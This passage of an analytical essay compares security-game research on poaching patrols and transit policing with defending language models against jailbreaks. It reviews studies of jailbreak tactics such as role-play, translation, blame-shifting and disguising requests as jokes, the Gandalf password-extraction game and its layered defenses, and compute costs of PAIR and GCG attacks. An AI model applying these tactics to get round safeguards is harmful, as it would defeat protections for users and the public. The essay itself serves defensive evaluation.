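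The defender has to adjust gradually. In the two-target game, a guard who always moves to the last target attacked loses 2.5 on average, because the attacker alternates between taking 4 from one target and 1 from the other. That is about three times the maximin loss. A team that sets aside all its other work to patch the latest viral jailbreak is making a similar mistake.

Barth and colleagues' method requires that the defender can move its budget freely and that no single attack is catastrophic. A developer can reassign its staff fairly freely, but while a jailbreak that produces a rude joke is not catastrophic, one that helps someone make a nerve agent could be. The method also spends nothing on weaknesses that nobody has attacked yet. This saves money on minor harms, but it leaves the most dangerous weaknesses open until someone has exploited them, so the developer has to move first on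 those.

A defender who learns from attacks also gives attackers a reason to mislead. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of ride-sharing drivers who sometimes logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and logged back on. The fake attacks that Butler and colleagues analyze would similarly teach the defender to expect careless attackers. Jailbreakers could flood a model with weak role-play prompts to draw its developer's effort away from blocking ciphers.

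Barth and colleagues' guarantee covers such tricks because it assumes an attacker who knows the defender's method and may behave in any way. But it limits the attacker's average return over many attacks, and an attacker who wants one dangerous answer may not mind a thousand failed prompts. That attacker could also save a working jailbreak until it is needed, which takes no effort and leaves no trace in the developer's logs.

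## What records of real attackers show

Most attackers leave some trace, and these traces are the best evidence of how limited attackers are. Security game researchers first found a large supply of them in wildlife parks. As De Nittis and Trovò point out, poachers attack often, do little surveillance and put little effort into each attack, so a park builds up attack records that an airport does not. In these respects, casual jailbreakers resemble poachers more than they resemble terrorists.

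### Twelve years of snares

Rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park patrol on foot, remove the wire snares they find and record the locations. *CAPTURE* (Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues, 2016) used records from 2003 to 2014 to predict where rangers would find signs of poaching the following year. It divided the park into more than 2,500 squares, each a kilometer wide.

SUQR fits these records badly. It assumes that rangers see every attack, that poachers' choices in one season don't depend on the last, and that the number of poachers is known. CAPTURE drops all three assumptions. It gives the chance that poachers attack square $i$ in season $t$ as

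$$P(\text{attack}) = \sigma\big(w_1 a_{t-1,i} + w_2 c_{t,i} + w_3 \cdot x_{t,i} + w_0\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $a_{t-1,i}$ is 1 if poachers attacked the same square last season and 0 if not, $c_{t,i}$ is the rangers' coverage, and $x_{t,i}$ lists features such as animal density, slope and distance to a road. A separate equation gives the chance that rangers find an attack:

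$$P(\text{found} \mid \text{attack}) = c_{t,i}\,\sigma\big(v \cdot x_{t,i} + v_0\big).$$

Nguyen and colleagues measured accuracy by how often a model ranked a random square with recorded poaching above a random square without it. Guessing would score 0.5. For poaching of large animals such as elephants and buffalo, SUQR scored 0.575 and CAPTURE scored 0.75. A version of CAPTURE that left out poachers' past activity scored 0.71, so most of the gain probably came from allowing for attacks that rangers had missed.

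The fitted weight on coverage, $w_2$, was negative every year but varied widely. For one season and type of poaching, it was −1.78 in 2013 and −17.39 in 2014. Ten more percentage points of coverage would cut the odds of an attack by 16% with the 2013 weight and by 82% with the 2014 weight. Nguyen and colleagues infer from this that patrols influenced poachers more in 2014. But they trained the model on four-year periods that moved forward one year at a time, so neighboring estimates should have shared most of their data. The jump probably has more to do with sparse records than with a change in poachers' behavior.

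### What the searchers missed

O'Kelly, Rowcliffe and colleagues (*Experimental estimation of snare detectability for robust threat monitoring*, 2018) set harmless imitation snares at 115 spots in a Cambodian forest to learn how many a patrol misses. Two teams then searched each plot separately. The teams included local people, and team leaders had tried to recruit those who had hunted with snares. Each search still found only about 20% of the snares, and the two searches together found 30%.

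Correcting for missed attacks can still undercount them, as the two searches show. The first round found 21 snares and the second found 25, with 11 found in both. A standard formula for estimating hidden populations multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which gives about 48 snares, less than half the true number. The formula assumes that every snare is equally easy to find, but some were evidently easier for both teams. A developer whose two red teams keep finding the same jailbreaks could likewise wrongly conclude that few remain.

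Uneven patrols distort the records further. Suppose two squares both contain snares, and each visit has a 20% chance of finding one. If rangers visit one square ten times and the other once, they have an 89% chance of recording poaching in the first and a 20% chance in the second. A model that treated the records as complete would predict that poachers prefer heavily patrolled squares. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) found that the share of squares with recorded poaching rose with patrol effort in two Ugandan parks and one Cambodian sanctuary.

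### Decision trees against CAPTURE

A model that allows for missed attacks can have trouble separating how common poaching is from how often rangers detect it. If rangers find poaching on 2% of visits, poachers may be active in 10% of squares with rangers detecting a fifth of the activity, or active in every square with rangers detecting 2% of it. Both explanations fit the average equally well. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, Kar, Ford and colleagues report that CAPTURE sometimes predicted near-certain attacks on 80% of squares. They suggest that the model could score well during fitting by predicting what rangers would find, even when it predicted poorly where poachers would go.

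Their alternative, INTERCEPT, combines five decision trees, each of which classifies a square by a series of yes-or-no questions about its features. INTERCEPT predicts that a square is a likely target if at least three trees classify it as one. In the table, precision is the share of predicted targets where rangers recorded poaching, and recall is the share of squares with recorded poaching that the model predicted as targets.

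| Model | Precision, 2014 | Recall, 2014 | Precision, 2015 | Recall, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict attacks everywhere | 3% | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| CAPTURE | 25% | 39% | 13% | 63% |
| CAPTURE with past patrols only | 8% | 48% | 11% | 57% |
| INTERCEPT | 37% | 45% | 63% | 41% |

The version of CAPTURE that uses only past patrols is more realistic for forecasting, because poachers may not know the current patrol plan, but it did little better than predicting attacks everywhere.

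Kar and colleagues concluded that simple decision trees suit sparse, noisy records better than complex models related to quantal response. This seriously challenges behavioral models, but it doesn't show which model would best predict how poachers respond to new patrols.

Later evidence is more favorable to the older mathematics. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven forecasting methods, all with the same simple correction for missed snares. One was logistic regression, which uses the same S-shaped curve as CAPTURE. In Murchison Falls, another Ugandan park, it averaged 0.367 on a measure that combines precision and recall. It beat four methods that are more complex, and only the paper's own system (0.411) and one other neural network (0.384) did better. In Queen Elizabeth park, only the paper's own system beat it.

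Some parks have 20 years of records, but Kong and colleagues train on at most three years of data because changes in staffing, land use and prices for wildlife products make older records misleading. Jailbreak data probably go out of date faster, since models and attack tools change within months.

### Testing forecasts in the field

Rangers first tried INTERCEPT's forecasts for one month, in two rarely patrolled areas of Queen Elizabeth park. They recorded 25 signs of illegal activity, compared with a historical average of 2.28 a month in and around those areas. They found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and ten antelope snares that poachers had not yet set. But 19 of the 25 findings were signs of trespassing, such as litter and ashes. There was also no control group, so the increase might have come from patrolling neglected areas more, rather than from the forecasts.

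A later test of a different model had a comparison group. In *Evaluation of Predictive Models for Wildlife Poaching Activity through Controlled Field Test*, Gholami, Ford and colleagues had rangers patrol 27 areas over eight months without knowing which ones the model considered high-risk. The five high-risk areas produced 15 snare sightings in 130 km of patrols, and the 22 low-risk areas produced four in 322 km. The high-risk areas therefore had about nine times as many sightings per kilometer, but the sightings were clustered. Rangers found snares in two of the five high-risk areas and three of the other 22. If five areas with snares were scattered at random among the 27, at least two would fall in the high-risk group about 22% of the time.

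Xu, Gholami and colleagues then ran larger tests with three risk groups, again without telling rangers which was which. The table shows the share of patrolled squares where rangers found poaching.

| Test | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, November–December 2017 | 33% | 24% | 20% |
| Murchison Falls, January–March 2018 | 47% | 21% | 8% |
| Srepok, Cambodia, December 2018–January 2019 | 33% | 13% | 0% |
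| Srepok, Cambodia, February–March 2019 | 32% | 8% | 0% |

The results from Srepok, in Cambodia, are more convincing than those from Murchison Falls. In Murchison Falls, rangers walked about twice as far in each high-risk square as in each low-risk one, perhaps because their own experience agreed with the model. Per kilometer walked, they recorded poaching in slightly more medium-risk squares than high-risk ones. This measure somewhat understates the poaching rate in heavily searched squares, because each square counts only once however many snares it holds. In Srepok, rangers put similar effort into all three risk groups and found nothing in the low-risk one.

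Poachers are therefore predictable enough that records can help rangers decide where to search. These tests measured how well the models forecast poaching, not whether patrols based on the forecasts reduced it.

### Do poachers respond to patrols?

Poachers see little of the rangers' strategy. In *Game Theory on the Ground*, Xu, Perrault and colleagues count 89,491 patrol observations in Queen Elizabeth National Park from 2010 to 2016, of which only 111 were direct sightings of poachers. They suggest that poachers learn about patrols mainly when their snares disappear.

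To look for deterrence, they modeled the chance that rangers find poaching in a square as

$$\sigma\big(a_i + \beta\,e_{\text{now}} + \gamma\,e_{\text{past}}\big),$$

where $a_i$ is the square's own attractiveness and $e_{\text{now}}$ and $e_{\text{past}}$ are current and past patrol effort. Including current effort matters because a longer search finds more snares. The estimate of $\gamma$ was negative in both Ugandan parks and over every time period. At the yearly scale it was −0.306, so an increase of one standard deviation in last year's patrols cut the odds of finding poaching this year by 26%. When they replaced past effort with past finds, the cut was 40%, which fits the idea that poachers notice missing snares more than passing rangers.

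This is evidence that poachers respond to defense, though the result for past finds may be overstated. A square with unusually many finds one year will usually have fewer the next, even if nobody was deterred. Since the model estimates each square's attractiveness from the same seven years of data, this return to normal can look like deterrence.

Xu and colleagues also report that poachers move to nearby squares, because poaching was more likely in squares whose neighbors had past finds. The same pattern would appear if poaching rose and fell across a whole neighborhood at once, so the evidence for displacement is weaker.

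Attackers may respond more to a defense they can see. *The effect of warning signs on the presence of snare traps* reports that in one part of a Ugandan rainforest with warning signs, patrols found snares on a smaller share of days in the second year than in the first. A neighboring part without signs showed no clear change. With only two areas, something other than the signs could explain the difference, but warnings are easy enough to add that developers could reasonably test them on jailbreakers.

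### Two million conversations

Public collections of chatbot conversations are the closest equivalent to ranger records for jailbreaking. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combines six of them, totaling 2.2 million conversations. Nearly 90% came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, which record ordinary chatbot use. The rest included conversations people chose to share online and transcripts of two red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON.

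Automatic classifiers scored the toxicity of each side's messages. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the model scored above 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user did. This gave 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures. They then compared the groups in a sample of about 104,000 conversations on 12 measures of complexity, including length, variety of vocabulary, reading level, how far the text could be compressed and how predictable it was to a small language model.

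Creo and colleagues measured the differences with Cliff's delta. For length, this is the chance that a random jailbreak message is longer than a random normal one, minus the chance that it is shorter. A value of 0 means no tendency either way, and they treated absolute values below 0.15 as negligible. Only three of 36 comparisons exceeded 0.15. The largest was 0.20, which means a message from a successful jailbreak was longer than a normal one about 60% of the time.

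They argue from this that jailbreakers have reached a practical ceiling, perhaps set by the limits of human thought and language. They add that users' prompts in WildChat grew no more complex over time, while the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. If they are right, the attacks developers face will stay about as complex as they are now, at least until researchers publish more sophisticated ones for others to copy.

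The labels are a poor basis for such a strong claim because they rely on toxicity scores, which don't reliably identify harmful answers. Someone who swears at a chatbot and gets an insult back counts as a successful jailbreaker, and a user who politely extracts instructions for a weapon can count as normal. The labels also don't account for intent, which Creo and colleagues deliberately ignored because it is hard to measure.

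Such errors make the groups look more alike than they are. Suppose that a share $f$ of the conversations labeled as jailbreaks are real ones, that a share $g$ of those labeled normal are also jailbreaks, and that the mislabeled conversations are otherwise typical of their true group. Then

$$\delta_{\text{measured}} = (f-g)\,\delta_{\text{true}}.$$

If only 20% of the labeled jailbreaks were real and almost none of the conversations labeled normal were jailbreaks, a true difference of 0.7 would appear as 0.14, which they would call negligible. Nobody knows the value of $f$ for these data.

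A ceiling on sophistication would also have to hold for the most sophisticated attackers, while Cliff's delta mostly reflects typical ones. Creo and colleagues checked whether complexity followed a power law, in which extreme cases are relatively common, and found that it did not. But many other distributions also have no upper limit. Complicated text also doesn't make a jailbreak clever, since a short request in a rare language may get through where a long, elaborate story fails.

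People may also have kept their prompts simple because simple prompts worked. By these labels, a third of attempts succeeded. The best evidence against this explanation is that WildChat users didn't write more complex prompts after the models improved in 2023, although the improvement was modest. The study suggests that most people who send toxic prompts put little work into them, but it can't show how much better they could do if they had to.

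### Simple prompts, varied tricks

Users in the same two large collections look more inventive in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), which produced the WildJailbreak test. The researchers started with single-turn conversations that a moderation filter had flagged, including those where it had flagged only the model's reply, because the filter sometimes missed subtle prompts. They then kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that got a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model.

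The researchers listed 35 tactics by hand from about 200 prompts, then had GPT-4 look for more in the rest. It identified 105,438 uses of a tactic, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters of similar descriptions. Tactics included putting a content warning before the harmful part, telling the model it would be to blame if it refused, and disguising requests as jokes. The average prompt combined about six tactics, compared with fewer than five for PAIR and two other automated methods.

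The number of clusters depends on how GPT-4 described each tactic and how similar two descriptions had to be before they were merged. Selecting prompts that worked probably also raised the number of tactics per prompt. Even so, *WILDTEAMING at Scale* found far more variety in these users' prompts than in existing collections of jailbreak templates, although nobody had told the users to break the model. Many people who each make a limited effort can still produce a wide range of attacks together.

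This variety makes λ hard to interpret. Suppose half of all jailbreakers always use role-play, the other half always use translation, and one of the two works much better. The combined records would show an even split, so fitting a quantal response model to them would give λ = 0, which means random choice. But nobody is choosing at random, and each person may be using the method that suits their skills. Records that link prompts to accounts could separate these explanations, because only random choosers would switch methods.

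### The skilled minority

Expert testers show what a small number of people can do with more time. Davies reported 7 hours for some models, and 1,700 hours were behind the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's newer filters, but these figures measure different things and don't form a trend. A single success also gives only a rough estimate of the average effort required. If such discoveries arrive at random, one in 1,700 hours is statistically compatible with an average from about 300 hours to more than 60,000. Three hundred hours is about two months of full-time work for one person, which would stop nearly everyone in the chatbot records but not a well-funded group.

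Skill matters less once tools are available, and AI models can now search for jailbreaks for people who couldn't find them on their own. The mix of attackers a developer faces can therefore change quickly, even if no individual gets better at choosing how to attack.

Suppose the first target in the two-target game has 90% coverage, and the attackers are a mix of people with λ = 1 and best responders, who never choose that target. The table shows the single λ an analyst would fit to all the attacks together.

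| Share of best responders | Attacks on the first target | Fitted λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 34% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 19% | 2.9 |

When 10% of attackers are best responders, the fitted value is close to that of a slightly more careful population, so it hides the best responders, who matter most. The 93% coverage plan, designed for λ = 1, beats maximin only while best responders make up less than 42% of attackers. If their share started at 10% and doubled every six months, it would reach that limit in about a year.

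## How to test a defense when attackers do not cooperate

Ranger and chatbot records show how people attacked defenses already in place. Anyone choosing a new defense needs to know how it will perform, but real attackers won't take part in trials. ARMOR's developers faced this problem soon after the Los Angeles airport police began using their program. In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) asked what kinds of evidence could show that such a program makes an airport safer.

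### What a proof of optimality leaves out

Computer scientists usually evaluate a scheduling program by proving that its answers are optimal and measuring how fast it finds them. Taylor and colleagues argue that both tests may be largely irrelevant to security. A proof shows that a schedule is the best one for the game as the designers defined it, but the payoffs may be wrong, attackers may not behave as the model assumes, and officers may not follow the schedule.

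*Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) reports that the sheriff's department tried TRUSTS patrol schedules on the Los Angeles Metro five times and that interruptions disrupted four of the attempts. An officer who stops to write a citation misses the next train, which the rest of the schedule depends on. In simulations where officers abandoned the schedule after the first delay, raising the probability of a delay from zero to 5% increased fare evasion from 11.2% to 74.3%. The designers then rewrote the program so that officers could request a new schedule from wherever they were, and in simulation the same delays hardly affected evasion.

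The most important results of a security program are the hardest to measure. Attacks on airports are rare, a weapon that gets past a checkpoint leaves no record, and nobody can count the attackers the program deterred. Running the program only on alternate days would provide a comparison, but Taylor and colleagues call this impractical at best and unethical at worst. They recommend combining several kinds of indirect evidence instead.

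### Simulated and paid attackers

The easiest evidence to get comes from the game model. Taylor and colleagues calculated that three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR would do more for the police than six scheduled uniformly at random. This calculation assumes that attackers best-respond and have the payoffs the experts supplied. ARMOR chooses its schedule by maximizing the police's payoff under those same assumptions, so with equal numbers of dogs it could not have done worse than the uniform schedule.

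Calculations like these are more useful for finding which assumptions matter. When Taylor and colleagues quadrupled the police's loss from every successful attack, the schedules for one and three checkpoints did not change, and the schedule for two changed only slightly. Letting attackers break ties at random or against the police also made little difference. Rahman and colleagues found that tie-breaking had a large effect in one of their computer networks, so planners need to check its effect in each game.

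Experiments with paid participants test how people choose, which a simulation has to assume. In ARMOR's experiments, participants tried to steal treasure from guarded locations and were paid according to their results. Some saw nothing of the defense, while others saw more, up to the exact probabilities. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform random ones in every condition. But almost any plan that gives valuable targets more protection should beat a uniform random one, so the result doesn't show which attacker model is best. The laboratory comparisons of quantal response, SUQR and MATCH are better evidence for choosing a model, although their participants weren't real attackers either.

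### Before and after

Before ARMOR, the airport police staffed one checkpoint a day in a repeating order. Afterwards they ran several and moved them during the day. The security budget had also grown, so a fall in crime would not have shown that ARMOR's scheduling helped.

In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms, and one of the vehicles held more than a dozen handguns. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging but not conclusive. To judge the result, we would need to know how many vehicles the police searched and what they had found in earlier months. Taylor and colleagues suggest comparing arrests at checkpoints with arrests made by other methods. If only checkpoint arrests rose, better checkpoints would be a more likely explanation than more criminals. The police considered these figures too sensitive to share.

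The Coast Guard was more open about its patrols in Boston. An and colleagues published charts of visits to each area before and after PROTECT, with the numbers blurred. Before PROTECT, crews made few patrols on one day of the week and many on another, and did not consistently visit the most valuable areas more often. Afterwards, the weekly dip disappeared, and those areas consistently got more visits. This is good evidence that crews carried out a less predictable plan, but it doesn't show how attackers would respond.

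Crews also began to report some illicit activity in the port, having documented none before PROTECT, and An and colleagues count this in the program's favor. But if crews had still reported none, the Coast Guard could have credited deterrence, so these reports are a weak test of the program.

### Mock attackers and blind ratings

The Coast Guard also had a staff team assess the port from the viewpoint of terrorists linked to Al-Qaeda, taking account of their skills, resources and commitment. The team concluded that patrols deterred attackers better after PROTECT than before. Such a team can notice weaknesses that a model leaves out. But An and colleagues give no figures, and the team was not independent, since its advice had helped persuade the designers to adopt quantal response. The team also gave boat crews new guidance on how to patrol, so its conclusion reflects the combined effect of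 PROTECT and that guidance.

Full mock attacks on an airport are rare because armed officers might shoot the testers. Some security staff have to know in advance, which makes the test less realistic, and one attempt may not be representative. Red teams that attack language models don't face this physical danger and can repeat an attack thousands of times.

Another way to limit bias is to hide the source of each plan from the people judging it. *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) describes a one-day counterterrorism exercise in which about 80 officers patrolled ten Metro stations. The officers followed a plan by human schedulers and then a game-theoretic plan, for three hours each and with the same total patrol time. Every 30 minutes, observers at each station rated their agreement with 12 statements about security. The game-theoretic plan got higher ratings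 on 11 of them. Milind Tambe, who leads the research group, says in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (*Milind Tambe on game theory in security applications*) that the observers did not know who had made each plan.

Hiding the source of each plan prevents favoritism but not all other biases. According to a longer account by Delle Fave and colleagues, the human plan ran from 9 a.m. to noon and the game-theoretic plan from 1 p.m. to 4 p.m., so the officers had already practiced for three hours before starting the second plan. The observers also rated how secure a station seemed, which may differ from how hard it would be to attack. The clearest benefit was the planning time saved, since the human schedulers needed a full day to produce a plan that simply gave every station 45 minutes.

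Tambe lists seven kinds of evidence in the interview, and all of them favor the group's programs. The developers, or agencies working with them, produced most of this evidence. Coast Guard staff co-wrote the PROTECT evaluation, an officer of the sheriff's department co-wrote the Metro studies, and Tambe co-founded a security company, ARMORWAY. These ties don't make the results wrong, but the developers also chose what to compare their programs with, usually human schedulers or uniform random schedules. They did not field-test one attacker model against another.

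### The Los Angeles Metro trial

The strongest field evidence comes from a trial of fare inspections on the Metro's Blue Line in July and August 2013. On each of 21 weekdays, a team of two officers patrolled for up to two hours, following instructions on a phone. The game-theoretic program generated the schedule on 11 days, and on the other ten the phone picked each move uniformly at random from those available. The officers did not know which kind of schedule they had. They could request a new schedule after a delay, or move to a better place if they thought the current one was a waste of time.

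Delle Fave and colleagues counted every warning, citation and arrest as a capture.

| | Game-theoretic schedules | Uniform random schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 11 | 10 |
| Total patrol time | 855 minutes | 765 minutes |
| Captures per 30 minutes | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Passengers checked per 30 minutes | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Captures as a share of passengers checked | 16.0% | 15.7% |
| Days on which officers chose to move elsewhere | 0 | 8 |

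The game-theoretic schedules produced 63% more captures, a statistically significant difference. But the significance tests treated each half hour as independent, even though half hours from the same patrol share officers and that day's riders. The result is therefore somewhat less certain than the tests suggest.

Officers caught about 16% of the passengers they checked under both kinds of schedule, so the program's extra captures came almost entirely from checking 59% more people. The program uses passenger counts to send officers to busy trains and stations, while the random schedules often sent them somewhere quiet. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that always patrolling the most crowded places, which requires no theory of fare evaders, might have matched or beaten their program, but they had no time to test it. They argue that riders would eventually learn to avoid such patrols.

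The trial was too short to test that argument. At the reported rates, the officers checked about 4,300 passengers on a rail system with roughly 300,000 riders a day. Hardly anyone could have learned the inspection probabilities, let alone responded to them. Delle Fave and colleagues say the trial was "essentially testing a maximin strategy", which in this zero-sum game is the same as the Stackelberg strategy. The trial therefore supports the schedules but does not test the assumption that riders observe them and best-respond, since riders who evaded out of habit would have produced the same result.

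Delle Fave and colleagues propose a trial lasting about a year to see how riders react. The number of captures would be a poor measure of this, because it would fall if more riders started buying tickets. Checking a separate random sample of riders the same way throughout would show whether evasion had changed and give a better estimate of how common it is. To convert simulated losses into dollars, the designers used a conservative estimate that 6% of riders were potential evaders, far below the 16% of checked riders whom officers caught.

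### Gandalf: 279,675 attacks with a known result

Taylor and colleagues point out that fraud detection is easier to evaluate than airport security. Fraud is common, investigators can often tell afterwards which cases they missed, and a company can try several detection methods on the same live data. Language model developers have most of these advantages.

In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) use them in an online game run by Lakera, the AI security company where they work. Players try to make a language model reveal a secret password. This is simpler than getting help with a weapon, but success is easy to verify because a player has to enter the right password to advance. In a five-week experiment in 2024, 15,448 players submitted 279,675 prompts. The game randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks, and randomized the order of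 the three intermediate defenses.

Pfister and colleagues measure attackers and ordinary users separately. The attacker failure rate (AFR) is the share of attack sessions that end without a success. The session completion rate (SCR) is the share of harmless sessions in which the defense blocks nothing. The developer chooses a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and looks for the defense with the highest value of

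$$V = (1-w)\,\text{AFR} + w\,\text{SCR}.$$

Choosing $w$ means deciding how many blocked users are worth one prevented attack. In one test, Pfister and colleagues resubmitted players' final prompts to three defenses: a word filter, a second model that checks replies, and a detailed set of instructions. Blocking a prompt when any of the three flagged it stopped 87% of attacks but let through 62% of harmless prompts written to look suspicious. Blocking only when all three flagged it stopped 15% of attacks and let through 99% of the harmless prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and all the harmless ones look suspicious, the stricter rule is better only when a successful attack does more harm than about 513 wrongly blocked prompts.

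Counting blocks can also miss harm to users. With the detailed instructions, GPT-4 rarely refused harmless prompts, but its typical reply to them was about 15% shorter than with no defense.

The attacker failure rate depends on the players as well as the defense. A player who gets bored and leaves counts as a failure, so someone with a stronger motive might succeed against the same defense. The players' skill and practice also affect the rate. When GPT-3.5 acted as a general chatbot with a short instruction to protect the password, 21% of attack sessions failed. When the game added the second model as a checker, 15% failed. Adding a checker shouldn't weaken a defense, so the rate probably fell because players faced the checker only after beating the short instruction, by which point the weaker players had dropped out.

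Pfister and colleagues also report how many prompts successful players needed. For GPT-4 as a general chatbot, the average rose from 4.7 with the short instruction to 33.9 with the detailed one and 86.6 with all the defenses combined. This average can mislead because it leaves out everyone who failed. In one version of the game, 83% of sessions against the combined defense failed, but the successful players needed only two prompts on average.

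The most promising defense ends a session after a set number of blocked prompts. Pfister and colleagues examined sessions in which the winning prompt got past every defense. A limit of three blocked prompts would have ended 75% of these sessions before the winning prompt, because the players had triggered the defenses earlier. How often the limit ends a harmless user's session depends on what they ask. If the defense wrongly blocks 1% of a user's prompts, about one in 9,000 ten-prompt sessions reaches the limit. If it wrongly blocks 38%, as the stricter rule did with suspicious-looking prompts, about 80% do.

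But the 75% comes from replaying old prompts, and the players who wrote them didn't know about the limit and couldn't react to it. A real jailbreaker might test more cautiously or open a new session, so the figure is probably too high. Checking this would take another experiment in which players face the limit.

### Measuring attacks in computing power

Ten attempts by a person pasting templates take far less computation than ten rounds of an optimization program, but a standard attack success rate counts them equally. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) propose counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses. Running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ words or word fragments takes about $2NL$ operations. They add up the operations used by the target model, any model that writes the attacks, and the model that judges the replies, then plot the share of harmful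 requests that have succeeded against the average computation used so far.

Two measures summarize each curve: the computation needed to reach 50% success and the average success gained per unit of computation. The table gives the first measure, in trillions of operations, for attacks of up to ten steps. The template attack picks at random from eight known tricks. PAIR revises its prompt after each reply, and GCG searches for strings of symbols.

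| Model | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, before any safety training | 9 | 11 | 59 |
| Tulu 3, after learning from example answers | 52 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Tulu 3, after learning from preferences | 41 | 80 | 521 |
| Tulu 3, final version | 26 | 72 | 504 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 23 | 39 | 400 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21 | 31 | Not reached |
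| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 25 | 45 | 189 |

Tulu 3 was hardest to jailbreak after the first stage of training, and the later stages made it easier. Extra safety training for Qwen3-4B made the two attacks that use ordinary language harder but left the model more vulnerable to GCG, so a developer who tested only one attack could misjudge the training's effect. The effort needed to jailbreak Qwen3-4B also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, from cybercrime at the low end to harassment at the high end, so an average over all requests would hide the weakest area.

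The computation figures are hard to compare across model sizes. GCG needed 20 times as much computation against the larger Qwen2.5 model as against the smaller one, but the larger model is about 15 times as big, so each step takes about 15 times as much computation. Most of the increase therefore comes from the model's size rather than better resistance. The totals also look too low. By the formula, the judge alone would use about 32 trillion operations to read one typical exchange, which is more than several of the totals in the table. Comparisons between training stages of the same model are more reliable because the model's size stays the same.

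Computation is also an incomplete measure of the effort an attack takes, because inventing a new trick may require weeks of thought and almost no computing. Even GCG, the most computationally intensive attack here, took only three to ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or one to three minutes each, which would deter few people who know how to run it. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test attacks that adapt to a particular defense, and they counted every kind of harm equally. Their method can help a developer set the budget in an attacker model, but it doesn't show which attack people with that budget would choose.

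### A test that would separate the attacker models

None of these evaluations shows which attacker model is right. To find out, a developer could use each model to predict which attacks people will choose after a change to the defense, make the change, and score the predictions.

Suppose that role-play succeeds 25% of the time and translation 20%, and that 60% of attackers try role-play first. At least three explanations fit these numbers exactly. Attackers may be copying what they have seen on forums, whatever its success rate. They may be trying to pick the more successful method but choosing wrongly 40% of the time, however large the difference in success rates. Or they may follow quantal response with λ = 8.1 and make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger. More data on the same defense would not show which explanation is right.

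The developer now trains the model against role-play, and separate testers find that its success rate has dropped to 5% while translation stays at 20%. The three explanations now predict different things. Before any new attackers arrive, the developer gives the predictions to an outside organization, which later scores them with

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ln q(x_j),$$

where $x_j$ is the family that attacker $j$ chose and $q(x_j)$ is the probability the model gave to that choice. A score closer to zero is better. The last column assumes that 25% of the new attackers choose role-play.

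| Explanation | Role-play before the change | Predicted role-play after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 60% | 60% | −0.81 |
| A fixed rate of mistakes | 60% | 40% | −0.61 |
| Quantal response, λ = 8.1 | 60% | 23% | −0.56 |

About 60 attackers would usually be enough to distinguish 23% from 40%. But if role-play's success rate had fallen only to 15%, the second and third explanations would both have predicted 40%, and testing more attackers would not have helped distinguish them.

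The developer should randomly assign new attackers to the old or new defense, so that a change in forum fashion isn't mistaken for a response to the defense. The developer should also tell a random half of each group how often each family of attacks works. If only the informed half switches to translation, the others failed to switch because they were badly informed, not because they choose badly. Each person's first attempt should be analyzed separately from later ones, which also depend on what that person has learned.

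Researchers could run a rough first version of this test on data from Gandalf. Its players read a short description of each defense before attacking it, much as a follower observes a leader. Pfister and colleagues have sorted the players' prompts into categories, such as asking in another language or asking for a hint. Researchers could fit attacker models to some of the defenses and predict the mix of categories players used against the others. A true advance prediction would need a new round of the game, because the existing data are already public.

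Good predictions would not be enough to choose a defense. In the MATCH experiments, quantal response did little better than its rival even in the games where it predicted well. A second stage should therefore build one defense from each model, plus a maximin plan, all with the same budget and the same limit on refusing harmless users. The developer would assign each new attacker to one defense at random and compare the total harm under each. Expert testers who know each defense in detail should then attack all of them, to show how much worse each performs when its attacker model is wrong.

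This test would be most informative about casual attackers, because they are the people who play online games and appear in chat logs. Paying experts large rewards for harmless secrets would give some evidence about skilled attackers, but not about people who want a weapon. Each round should be short, because someone in one group could post a working prompt that people in another group use, which would spoil the comparison. A developer should not weaken protection against dangerous requests just to see how attackers respond. It can test with passwords or mildly prohibited content instead, and rely on expert testers for the dangerous requests.
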